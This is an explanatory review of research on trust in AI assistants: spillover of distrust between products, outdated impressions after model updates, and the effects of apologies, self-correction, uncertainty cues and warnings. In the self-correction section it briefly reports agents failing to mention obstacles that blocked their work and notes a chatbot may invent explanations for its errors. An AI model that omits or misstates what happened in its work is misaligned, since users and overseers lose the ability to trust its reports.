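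These cases show that spillover between organisations can happen, but not how often. Wang and Laufer selected crises that spread and did not compare them with crises that stayed within one organisation. Calculating an error rate from a list of known errors has the same problem.

A pre-publication version of Wang and Laufer's article makes the doubtful claim that a Cruise robotaxi accident lowered the share prices of competitors such as Waymo and Zoox. Neither company is publicly traded, since Waymo belongs to Alphabet and Zoox to Amazon. Several of the article's examples, including an Amazon recruitment tool that Reuters reported on in 2018, predate the spread of generative AI.

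Their main advice to an organisation caught up in someone else's crisis is to explain how it differs, and to back this up with evidence such as technical documentation or an outside endorsement. After a privacy breach at the facial recognition company Clearview AI in 2020, for example, Bank of America said it had never been a client. The advice fits the experiment in which learning about differences between algorithms removed the gap. But participants in that experiment had no reason to doubt what they read, whereas the public may not believe a company with an obvious interest in distancing itself from a scandal.

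### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Distrusting one AI system because another failed is a mistake only if one system's failure is a poor predictor of the other's. Longoni and colleagues think government algorithms are unlikely to be similar, because agencies either build their own or hire different contractors. Language models may have more in common, since their makers train them with similar methods and on much of the same public text.

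*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of models on two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

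Having the same maker explains only part of this. On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, but accuracy mattered more. According to their statistical model, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure would be 74 per cent. On the second leaderboard, the company and the underlying architecture mattered more than accuracy.

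This might mean that the best models are becoming more alike, but there are other possible explanations. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two students who had never met would choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. Answer keys also contain mistakes, so two accurate models may be marked wrong for the same right answer, which would make them appear to share more errors than they do.

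Shared errors make one AI system a less reliable check on another. Kim and colleagues had some models grade others and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. In an invented example, two assistants are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. If their errors are unrelated, they will give the same wrong answer on an average of 3.3 questions. If instead both are wrong on 40 of the same questions and choose the same option on 60 per cent of those, they will give the same wrong answer on 24. A user who trusted every answer they agreed on would then accept about seven times as many errors.

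They also simulated hiring. Each firm used a language model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked people at random. Some agreement between models is legitimate, because weak applicants should do badly everywhere. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects has some reason to expect the next to do the same.

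### Similar mistakes at different rates

The agreement figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show how often each model fails. Two models could give the same wrong answer whenever both err, even if one errs ten times as often. One system's failure can therefore be good evidence of the kind of mistake another system makes without being good evidence of how often it makes that mistake.

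In the broadcasters' audit of news answers, one assistant's failure rate was a good guide to the others' for accuracy, but not always for sourcing. All four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18 to 22 per cent of their answers, so someone who assumed that the others matched any one of them would have been wrong by at most 4 percentage points. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers and the other assistants in no more than 24 per cent, so someone who assumed that the others matched Gemini would have overestimated each of their rates by at least 48 points.

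All 13 models in *GhostCite* invented references, but the share of invalid references ranged from 14 to 95 per cent. Even models from the same company can differ greatly. On the satellite image questions in *EarthRecord* that required a map, GPT-6 Sol answered wrongly in 20 per cent of runs, compared with less than 1 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

The Beta-Binomial model can represent a sensible amount of spillover by counting another system's error as a fraction of an error. After eight right answers and two wrong ones, one more error by the same assistant lowers expected accuracy from 80 to 73 per cent. If a user counts a rival assistant's error as half an error, the estimate falls to 76 per cent (8 out of 10.5), or to 79 per cent if they count it as a tenth.

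How much of the trust lost in one system should carry over to another depends on what the two share. Nearly all of it should carry over when two organisations have bought the same software, and almost none when the failure came from something specific to one product, such as a faulty database connection. When one assistant invents court cases, a fairly large share should carry over to other assistants at first, because models probably invent citations for the same reason regardless of who makes them. As a user checks more of another assistant's citations, that assistant's own record should count for more and the first assistant's error for less.

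In the experiments, people reasonably lowered their expectations of failure when they learned that the algorithms had little in common. Their assumptions may be less sound when nobody tells them. Users rarely know which products run on the same model, so they have to guess, and the label "AI" covers systems as different as a benefits calculator and a chatbot. It is reasonable to check one chatbot's citations after reading that another invented a court case, but someone who refuses to use a carefully tested medical device for that reason is probably generalising too far.

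## How old experience meets new versions and products

A user's opinion of an AI system can be accurate when they form it and badly wrong a year later. Suppliers often replace the model behind a product, usually with a better one, but only people who still use the product or return to it see the improvement. Someone who gave up after a bad start may keep avoiding a system that would now serve them well.

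### Why people who leave don't find out

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They showed that anyone who repeats what has worked and drops what has not becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are. People who drop an option get no more evidence about it, so a mistaken low opinion lasts, whereas people who think too highly of an option keep using it and see the failures that correct their opinion.

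Suppose an assistant gets 70 per cent of tasks right and its failures are independent. The chance that a new user's first two tasks both fail is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, which is 90 of every 1,000 new users. If those 90 leave and the supplier later raises accuracy to 95 per cent, they will not experience the improvement.

In the Beta-Binomial model, users can end up with very different expectations. If they all start out expecting 70 per cent accuracy, and give that belief the weight of ten observations, two failures lower it to 58 per cent. Users who then leave keep that expectation, which is 37 points below the improved version's accuracy of 95 per cent. A user who started with two successes and then does 50 tasks with the improved version will expect about 91 per cent, only 4 points too low.

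The losses grow if people leave after any two failures in a row, not just two at the start. At 70 per cent accuracy, half of all users would leave by their tenth task, compared with only 2 per cent at 95 per cent accuracy.

An outdated opinion can come from an accurate judgement as well as from bad luck. An accountant who needs 90 per cent accuracy and finds that an assistant manages 70 has good reason to stop using it. Once the assistant improves, an accountant who still holds that opinion undertrusts it.

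### Using a system less

Many people keep using a system after it makes errors, but use it less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants saw an AI tool make errors in generating diagrams and then bid to use it. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Errors on easy tasks did not lower bids more than errors on hard ones, although Dreyfuss and Raux had found that failures on easy mathematics problems lowered people's expectations more.

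Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that, for a wide range of cases, reduced use is enough to cause the bias. In this invented example, users try the assistant that succeeds 70 per cent of the time on two tasks, then give it ten more if both attempts worked and only one more if either failed.

| First two tasks | Share of users | Further tasks | Average success rate over all tasks |
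|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | 10 | 75% |
| One right | 42% | 1 | 57% |
| Both wrong | 9% | 1 | 23% |

Even if everyone kept a perfect tally, the average user would see a success rate of about 63 per cent, 7 points below the true rate. This is because users with a lucky start do ten more tasks, which bring their tally closer to the true rate, while users with an unlucky start do only one more, which corrects theirs very little.

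A careful user would give less weight to such a short record. Denrell shows that ideally rational learners hold beliefs that are correct on average, but that under standard assumptions most of them end up rating an option below the average for its kind. A smaller number, who had good early experiences and kept using the option, rate it high enough to balance the low ratings. Lasting undertrust therefore doesn't prove that a user is prejudiced or reasons poorly.

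Avoiding this bias has a drawback. Denrell and March point out that people who are slower to give up on an option are less likely to reject a good one, but more likely to persist with a bad one.

People who have stopped using a product can still hear from others that it has improved, but this second-hand evidence may also be out of date. Denrell describes this problem in online reviews, where few customers buy a product with poor reviews, so few write new ones.

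An experiment on trust between people, described by the Association for Psychological Science, supports the theory. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. Those who learned how every stranger would have behaved became less cynical than those who learned this only about the strangers they had trusted. Experiments on AI often give participants this full feedback. Biswas and colleagues, for example, gave feedback after every problem, so their experiment could not show what happens to someone who stops using an assistant and sees no more of its answers.

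The theory also assumes that people notice failures. Using a system corrects overtrust only if the user can tell when an answer is wrong, and many errors in AI answers are hard to spot. Undertrust is therefore likely to outlast overtrust when failures are obvious, such as a file that won't open, but it may not when they are hard to detect, such as a plausible false citation.

### Updates that nobody announces

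People who keep using a product may not realise that the model has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs using face recognition software. Each person did eight searches. The software randomly used either a Microsoft model from 2017 or a better one from 2021 for each search, and participants then judged whether the model had changed since the previous search.

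Participants were right about whether the model had changed 49 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57 per cent of cases when there was one and in 62 per cent when there was none. The screen even showed the number of results for each search, and in a separate test the old model returned an average of 378 results and the new one 20.

Yet participants rated the new model more accurate, giving it 34 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 18 for the old one. They could evidently respond to better results without knowing that a different model had produced them. Their own performance improved less clearly. They found 63 per cent of the true matches with the new model and 56 per cent with the old one, but made false matches about as often with both.

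A silent update can improve current users' opinion of a product, but it gives former users no reason to return. Someone who doesn't know about an update also can't judge how much of their old experience still applies.

### Updates that users hear about

Announcing that an AI has improved can raise trust more than the improvement alone. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, had 300 people judge a simulated AI's labels for pictures of either shapes or animals. Some pictures were familiar, such as a circle or a cat, and others unfamiliar, such as a rare animal or an invented shape called a "Pyrangle". The AI was right 80 per cent of the time in the first phase, 20 per cent in the second and 80 per cent again in the third.

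Trust fell by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale after the second phase, when the model's accuracy dropped. Before the third phase, some participants read that developers had updated the model, others read a different message, such as an apology, and a comparison group read nothing. Accuracy then recovered equally for everyone, but trust only partly recovered in the comparison group. Among participants who read about an update, trust ended about 0.7 points higher than in the comparison group and exceeded its level before the errors began.

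A running count would predict partial recovery. A person who counts every answer equally has seen an overall success rate of 80 per cent after the first phase, 50 per cent after the second and 60 per cent after the third. News of an update is a reason to discount the earlier answers, which would bring the estimate back to 80 per cent.

Trust that ends up higher than it began is harder to justify, since the AI was no more accurate in the third phase than in the first. Participants may have expected an updated model to do better than it had so far. The message announcing the update also acknowledged the loss of trust and expressed hope that the person could trust the AI again.

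Participants received no feedback, so they could test the AI only on pictures they recognised. Their odds of accepting its label for an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high if it had just labelled a familiar one correctly. A returning user might similarly judge a new version by asking about things they already know. This test is sensible only if the system is about equally good at answering questions about things they don't know.

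People also tend to assume that updates are improvements. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected the moves of a software agent in a simple grid game. The agent then switched to a new strategy, which the researchers warned could be worse. Most participants saw the two strategies side by side before choosing which to keep.

When the new strategy was worse overall, people who compared it with the old one on the board they had just corrected chose the better strategy only 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. People who saw a board chosen to reveal the largest difference chose the better one 73 per cent of the time. An update can improve play on one board and worsen it on others, so some of the people who chose wrongly may have correctly judged what they saw. A supplier's demonstration of a new model on a few favourable tasks could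 mislead users in the same way.

It was reasonable to expect an update to help, since 65 per cent of updates improved the agent's overall play in a group that received every update automatically. Participants had also supplied the corrections themselves, which may have made them trust the result more than they would trust a company's update.

There is only weak evidence that repeated updates make early impressions fade. In *How does variation in AI performance affect trust in AI-infused systems* (2024), 27 people tried three versions of a simulated in-car voice assistant, making ten requests to each. They believed each version was an upgrade, but its accuracy was randomly set to 50, 70 or 90 per cent. The perceived accuracy of the first two versions had no detectable effect on trust in the third. But in the same analysis, the perceived accuracy of the third version also had no detectable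 effect, which suggests the study was too small to detect much.

An update may also affect people's stated trust in a model differently from their use of it. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, found that changing the explanations given with a model's advice could change how much people said they trusted the model, but did not affect how readily they followed the advice.

### A better version with different faults

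Long experience can become a disadvantage when an update changes which tasks a system gets wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal and colleagues, 2019) describes how users gradually learn when they can trust a system's answers. An update can make this knowledge obsolete.

A new version of an assistant can be more accurate overall and still lead to worse results if the user keeps relying on it in the old way. In an invented example, six of a user's ten daily tasks are letters and four are spreadsheets. The old assistant gets every letter right and every spreadsheet wrong, so it is 60 per cent accurate. The user has learned to do the spreadsheets alone and gets 90 per cent of them right, which brings the combined success rate to 96 per cent. The new version gets 80 per cent of both kinds of task right. If the user keeps to the old division of work and doesn't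 check the letters, the combined success rate falls to 84 per cent.

Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* reports that, on a simulated assembly line, updates that made an AI more accurate could reduce the combined performance of the AI and the person working with it if the new version did not match what the person had learned to expect. A newcomer with no habits to unlearn might at first get more from a new version than an experienced user does.

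### From chatbots and voice assistants to built-in AI

Companies increasingly put language models inside products that people already use. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot in the Edge browser to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. The students had used other conversational AI but not Copilot.

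They relied on what they had learned from those other products and search engines. Most thought of Copilot as a program that searches the web and summarises what it finds, which is fairly accurate, and some suspected that companies had paid to appear in its answers. They also brought conflicting rules about how to write a request. Some gave as much detail as possible, while others believed Copilot would miss details in a long request. When an answer was poor, they often blamed their own wording. Failures that users blame on themselves may do little to lower their trust in the system.

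The students knew that chatbots invent things, and past experience had made them wary of unsupported answers. Copilot's citations made its answers look supported, so the students worried less, and many saw no need to open the links. When one student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, a citation led to a training course on talking to people in distress, which happened to have "thyme" in its name.

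Many also believed that the same question would get the same answer in the future, as long as the sources had not changed. Someone who believes this has little reason to retry a failed request after a model update.

Ten of the 20 participants had used Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant, but Seymour and colleagues did not compare them with the rest, so the study cannot show how that experience affected their expectations. Earlier research they cite suggests that people tend to trust a conversational assistant less when it fails to meet their high expectations. It also suggests that people form simple ideas of what a voice assistant can do, and that these ideas don't develop much with use, partly because it is hard to present a long list of options aloud. Someone who has used Siri mainly to set timers might therefore never think to ask a more capable successor to compare two contracts.

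Trust in voice assistants also seems to depend on people's relationship with the company that makes them. Nothing the students said suggested that this was true of Copilot, or that they saw Microsoft differently from OpenAI. If that is typical, a bad experience with Siri might not count against Apple's next assistant in particular, but could still affect expectations of AI assistants in general. Twenty students at one university, 17 of them women, are too few to establish either point.

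### Two public failures

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. Within days, people were sharing overviews that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a small rock every day. Google restricted the feature and announced more than a dozen technical changes. By February 2026, the overviews correctly answered 91 per cent of the factual questions in Oumi's test, but there is no matching figure for May 2024, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

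The sampling problem is weaker for AI Overviews than for a chatbot, because they appear without the user choosing them. People who distrusted them in 2024 kept seeing new ones. This could correct their opinion only if they read the overviews and could tell that the answers were right. People who always scroll past them learn almost as little as people who have stopped using a chatbot.

In December 2024 the BBC complained about Apple's AI-generated summaries of phone notifications. One summary had made it look as if BBC News was reporting that a murder suspect had shot himself, when he had not. In January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. This stopped the errors, but it also left everyone, including satisfied users, without new evidence about the feature. Apple offered the news summaries again later that year, with a warning about mistakes. Users who kept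 them off would not have known whether they had improved.

Google and Apple both reacted to publicised errors, but neither case shows how long people's distrust lasted or whether it was common outside the news coverage. Use of AI Overviews is weak evidence of trust, since Google decides when to show them. People may also have switched off Apple's summaries because they preferred the original notifications.

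### Change over months and years

Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed 16 people who worked in, or had closely studied, medicine, law, journalism or the public sector. Interviewees in all four fields described views of AI tools becoming more positive with exposure, especially when an organisation had adopted the tools. One said that clinicians had not been interested at first but were now trying a secure language model that their institution had introduced across the hospital.

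An employer can counter the sampling problem by giving people who had dismissed the technology an easy occasion to try it again. Concern for their professional reputation may still discourage them. One interviewee in law called using ChatGPT for legal work "a little shameful." The interviews rely on people's memories of how attitudes changed. The researchers also found some candidates through the candidates' own published articles about AI, so the sample probably leaned towards people unusually interested in it.

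There is very little direct evidence about what happens after people give up on a product. The median participant spent 14 minutes on the experiment by Pareek and colleagues and about 25 minutes on the one by Solomon and colleagues, so neither experiment could show how people behave when they return to an AI after a year away. Comparing current users with people who left would not settle the question either, because those who left may have had different needs or no further use for the product.

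Researchers could test this better by recording why people stopped using a real assistant, waiting until it had measurably improved on the tasks it had failed, and then inviting a randomly chosen half of them to try it again. If the invited group then rated the assistant much more accurately and kept using it, outdated experience had probably kept them away. If they tried it and left again, they may have had other reasons for staying away.

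## What a system can say or do to restore well-founded trust

Trust repair means any effort to restore trust after a failure. Its four usual forms are apologies, denials, explanations and promises (Esterwood and Robert, 2022). All four can raise trust without making the system more reliable. This helps if the failure left the user trusting the system too little, but it creates overtrust if the user's lower opinion was accurate.

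### Why more trust is not always better trust

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Its user can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones, and accepts 80 per cent of each. The table uses invented numbers to show how three kinds of message might change what the user accepts.

| Message | Right answers accepted, out of 70 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 30 | Share of accepted answers that are right |
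|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 24 | 70% |
| Pleasing apology for an earlier error | 63 | 27 | 70% |
| Same disclaimer on every answer | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| Confidence label that tracks correctness | 63 | 9 | 88% |

The apology leads the user to accept more answers, both right and wrong, and the disclaimer leads them to accept fewer of both, because neither indicates which answers are wrong. Only the label helps the user accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

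A disclaimer can still improve calibration on average. Suppose an assistant is right 70 per cent of the time. A warning that lowers a user's estimate of its accuracy from 90 per cent to 70 makes the estimate correct, but the same warning would make a user who started at 60 per cent less well calibrated. Neither user would know which answers to reject.

Explanations can also affect people's confidence indiscriminately. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that, when judging whether claims were true, people who read a model's explanations were less confident than those who read retrieved evidence, both when their judgements were right and when they were wrong.

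### Apologies

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) tested which chatbot apologies people prefer. Its 162 participants read three conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user, Alice. The chatbot gave her a wrong reservation time, suggested nursing or teaching when she said she liked problem solving, and cited a research paper that did not exist.

Participants then chose between pairs of apologies. The rote apology was a plain "I'm sorry", the explanatory one added a cause for the error, and the empathic one acknowledged the effect on Alice. The same corrected answer followed all three.

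| Mistake | Choices | Order of preference | Statistically clear differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | 438 | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Biased career advice | 446 | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic ahead of both others |
| Invented citation | 442 | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

Across all 1,326 choices, people preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones and empathic ones to rote ones. The explanatory apology was less popular when the chatbot had given biased advice. In that case it blamed stereotypes in its training data, and some participants thought it was making excuses.

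These preferences may have little to do with trust. Only 4.5 per cent of the participants who chose an explanatory apology said it seemed more trustworthy. The experiment had no version without an apology, so it can't show whether apologising raises trust. Alice was also satisfied with the corrected answer every time, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a chatbot apologises and then errs again.

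An explanation could improve calibration if it is true and specific. When the chatbot said it had not allowed for a difference in time zones, users had a reason to check other bookings made across time zones. It explained the invented citation by saying that it answers from patterns in its training data without checking them, which is a reason to check all its references, including the replacement it had just offered. An empathic apology for wasting someone's time gives no such guidance. However, a chatbot that invents a citation may also invent the reason for its mistake, and few users could tell.

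### Self-correction

A system can also find and correct its own mistake. In Sen and Lee's *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), 120 people chatted with Drew, a social chatbot, about their day and favourite food. Drew then made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page. They rated Drew and their belief in the claim on seven-point scales.

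| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Expert chatbot | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections worked about equally well on the false belief, but people trusted Drew more when it corrected itself. Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damage to the chatbot's credibility, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because participants rated Drew only at the end and no group talked to a Drew that made no errors. Trust may have fallen in all three groups, but by less in the self-correction group.

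Higher trust after a self-correction can be well founded. If an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right and later corrects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, 92 of its final answers are right. But if it also changes 12 right answers to wrong ones, its accuracy stays at 80 per cent. Self-correction is therefore good evidence of reliability only if the system corrects more errors than it introduces.

People can learn very little about that from one corrected mistake. The researchers had planned both Drew's error and its correction, yet one participant concluded that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". To correct itself, a system must also report problems, and some agents don't do so reliably, as when OpenAI's models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work.

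When Drew made the correction, people who had disclosed more about themselves during the small talk changed their belief more (a correlation of 0.38). The correlation was close to zero when the correction came from elsewhere. Sen and Lee recommend building rapport so that users will take later corrections seriously, but rapport might also make people believe a chatbot's errors. One participant said that Drew had seemed credible "probably because he was so pleasant".

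### Repeated failures

The main evidence on repeated failures comes from research on robots. In *Three strikes and you are out!*, a University of Michigan study, 240 people worked with a robot that made a series of mistakes and responded to them with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. After three mistakes, none of these fully restored trust.

Apologies, explanations, promises and denials all failed to fully restore people's view of the robot's ability or integrity, according to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023). Over repeated interactions, the first three had similar effects, while denials consistently did worst. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *WSM-Aware HRI* that a person's attitudes influence how well a repair strategy works, so the same response may not work equally well on everyone.

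Full recovery of trust would often be a mistake, so these results don't necessarily show that trust repair failed. In the Beta-Binomial model, a system with eight right answers and two wrong ones has an expected accuracy of 80 per cent. Three more errors lower that to 62 per cent, and an apology doesn't raise it because it adds no right answers to the count. If a robot's apologies had restored all the lost trust without its work improving, its co-workers would have been overtrusting it.

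A promise differs from an apology because people can test it. Suppose a system promises that it has fixed a fault, and its user thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that this is true. The system will be wrong on 5 per cent of tasks if it has fixed the fault and 30 per cent if it has not. If the next answer is right, the chance that the promise was true rises to 58 per cent. If the next answer is wrong, the chance falls to 14 per cent, and a second wrong answer in a row lowers it to 3 per cent. It is therefore reasonable for a user to stop listening to promises after two failures.

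The robot experiments may make recovery look harder than it is. *When Robots Say No* (2025) notes that there may not have been enough time to repair trust before the next failure. A robot that had worked well for a month after its apology might have regained more trust. It would do so mainly through its record, much as a model update can restore trust by improving the answers.

### Stated uncertainty

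Besides apologizing after an error, a system can warn users beforehand that a particular answer may be wrong. To do this, it needs some internal sign of which answers are doubtful. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that models had such a sign but did not convey it in their ordinary explanations.

Each model's confidence was measured by the probability it assigned to its answer, or to the statement that its answer was true. Participants saw only the question, the answer and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Across all the experiments, 301 people each judged 40 answers.

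The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.50 and perfect separation would score 1.

| Model | Type of question | Model's own confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
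| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with a standard formula, which groups answers by the confidence people gave them:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − accuracy|)

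If people are 90 per cent confident in half the answers and 60 per cent of those are right, the gap is 30 points, which adds 15 points to the total error because it applies to only half the answers. If they are 50 per cent confident in the other half and half of those are right, that half adds nothing, so the total error is 15 points. For GPT-3.5's answers, people's actual error was about 29 points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

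The choice of questions probably exaggerated this overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. A person used to better answers would expect too much. But this does not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones when the models' own confidence did much better.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers without making them better at judging which answers were right. In a second set of experiments, the long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the briefest replies had about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People trusted the long explanations more, but their separation score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest replies, a difference that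 chance could explain. Like the pleasing apology in the first table, a long explanation raises trust in right and wrong answers alike.

People's confidence in an answer rose strongly as its opening changed from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". When the wording matched the model's own confidence, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers calculated this improvement afterwards from cases where the wording happened to match, and did not test a chatbot that chose its wording to fit its confidence.

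Matched wording helped participants judge the model more accurately, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most people didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Outside the experiment they could have looked it up, so a warning about a doubtful answer is most useful to someone who has time to check it.

The models in this study are now old, and the signal is only as reliable as the model's confidence. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites two other studies as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy together.

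A newer experiment shows that some ways of displaying a system's uncertainty can defeat the purpose of showing it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty shown for the whole answer, for relations within it, and for individual tokens (words or parts of words). Marking tokens made people agree with the AI more often, but the paper concludes that these cues may not help them detect errors. Showing uncertainty about relations led people to click fewer links, search the web less, and report relying more on the AI. They may have treated the displayed uncertainty as a substitute for checking, which would be safe only if the system rarely made errors with high confidence.

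### Reminders that AI can be wrong

Many chatbots carry a general notice that they can make mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such notices with the image task in which medical students had followed wrong advice about a third of the time. The simulated AI was again wrong about one type of image. Some participants read a warning first, and everyone later classified more images without advice.

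| Experiment | What participants read or received | Errors where the AI's advice was wrong | Later errors on the same type of image, without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | "20% of the recommendations" are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First | 80 per cent are correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | No accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| Second (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
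| Third (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | General warning, but no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, people who read about errors followed less of the wrong advice and did no worse where the advice was right. By contrast, the blanket disclaimer in this section's first table reduces acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. The difference is that these participants could judge the images for themselves. The warning probably prompted them to look more carefully, though it did not identify the wrong advice. It would help much less with a plausible court citation, because reading the text carefully doesn't reveal whether the case exists.

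Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. Their first experiment supports this only weakly, because the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was small enough to be due to chance. The only clear difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure, in the second half of the advice stage.

That experiment also shows why knowing a system's overall error rate is not enough. The AI was wrong on 17 per cent of images. People given no figure later estimated its error rate most accurately, at 22 per cent, compared with 27 per cent in the "20% wrong" group and 35 per cent in the "80% correct" group. But the people given no figure also followed the wrong advice most often.

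The general warning showed no clear benefit when Vicente and Matute tested it again in their third experiment. While the AI was giving advice, warned and unwarned participants performed almost equally, and both did far worse than people without it. The warning reduced errors during the advice stage by an average of about 8 percentage points across the second and third experiments, but the two results differed so much that this figure is only a rough guide.

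They also conclude that the warning in the third experiment made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes later. Unwarned participants differed clearly from those who had never received advice, while warned participants did not. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups (15 versus 24 per cent) was not statistically significant, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Warnings can also reduce trust in a system that deserves it. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

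### Interventions during use

A warning could be more precise if the system showed it only when a user seemed to trust the system too much. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that tries to do this. The chatbot keeps running scores from 0 to 1 for how trustworthy it is and how much the user trusts it, and subtracts the first from the second to get the gap.

The chatbot classifies a gap above a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, as overtrust, and an equally large negative gap as undertrust. It then displays a fixed message for that case. The overtrust message tells the user to verify the output carefully. A hidden operator can also add instructions that make the chatbot correct an error or explain its answer.

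Fifteen people used the system for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. The fixed message had very little effect when it appeared alone during overtrust, and the user's trust score stayed the same on 21 of those 26 steps. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases of overtrust, while explanations that only added background narrowed it in one of four.

The six-out-of-six result for corrections is less impressive than it looks, because Ding and colleagues counted a correction as positive evidence about the chatbot, which automatically raised its trustworthiness score. The user's trust also rose in three of the six cases. In one legal session, a correction closed a gap without changing the user's trust.

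Closing the gap by raising the chatbot's score to match the user's trust can be a real improvement. If a correction makes an answer right, a user who already trusted the answer no longer overtrusts it. But the score has to reflect the chatbot's actual accuracy on the task, and here it was based on an operator's judgements. It also started at 0.925 for everyone, based on the model's result on a general knowledge benchmark, so every user appeared to trust the chatbot too little at the start of a session.

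The test cannot show that corrections work better than explanations, because it had so few cases and the responses were not randomly assigned, and Ding and colleagues did not design it to. It does expose a practical problem for any system of this kind. After 16 of 25 drops in the chatbot's score, the user's trust did not change, perhaps because the user had not noticed anything wrong. To step in at the right moment, the system would have to detect errors that its user had missed. If it could do that reliably, it could correct them or mark the doubtful answers directly.

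## What surveys show about public trust and use

Most of the experiments on trust used simulated assistants, and many took less than an hour. In surveys, people answer questions about products they use in daily life, and the best samples represent whole countries. The results show how many people trust and use AI, but they are much weaker evidence of whether past failures explain those levels of trust and use.

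### How many people use AI

In February 2026, 49 per cent of American adults said they used AI chatbots, up from 33 per cent in August 2024. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey, in which the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?"

The two figures are not strictly comparable because in 2024 Pew asked "Have you ever used" such a chatbot, and only asked people who had heard of chatbots. Someone who had tried ChatGPT once and given up would have said yes to that question but could say no in 2026, so current use has probably grown by more than 16 points. Under the new wording, the 51 per cent who said no include both people who have never tried a chatbot and people who tried one and stopped.

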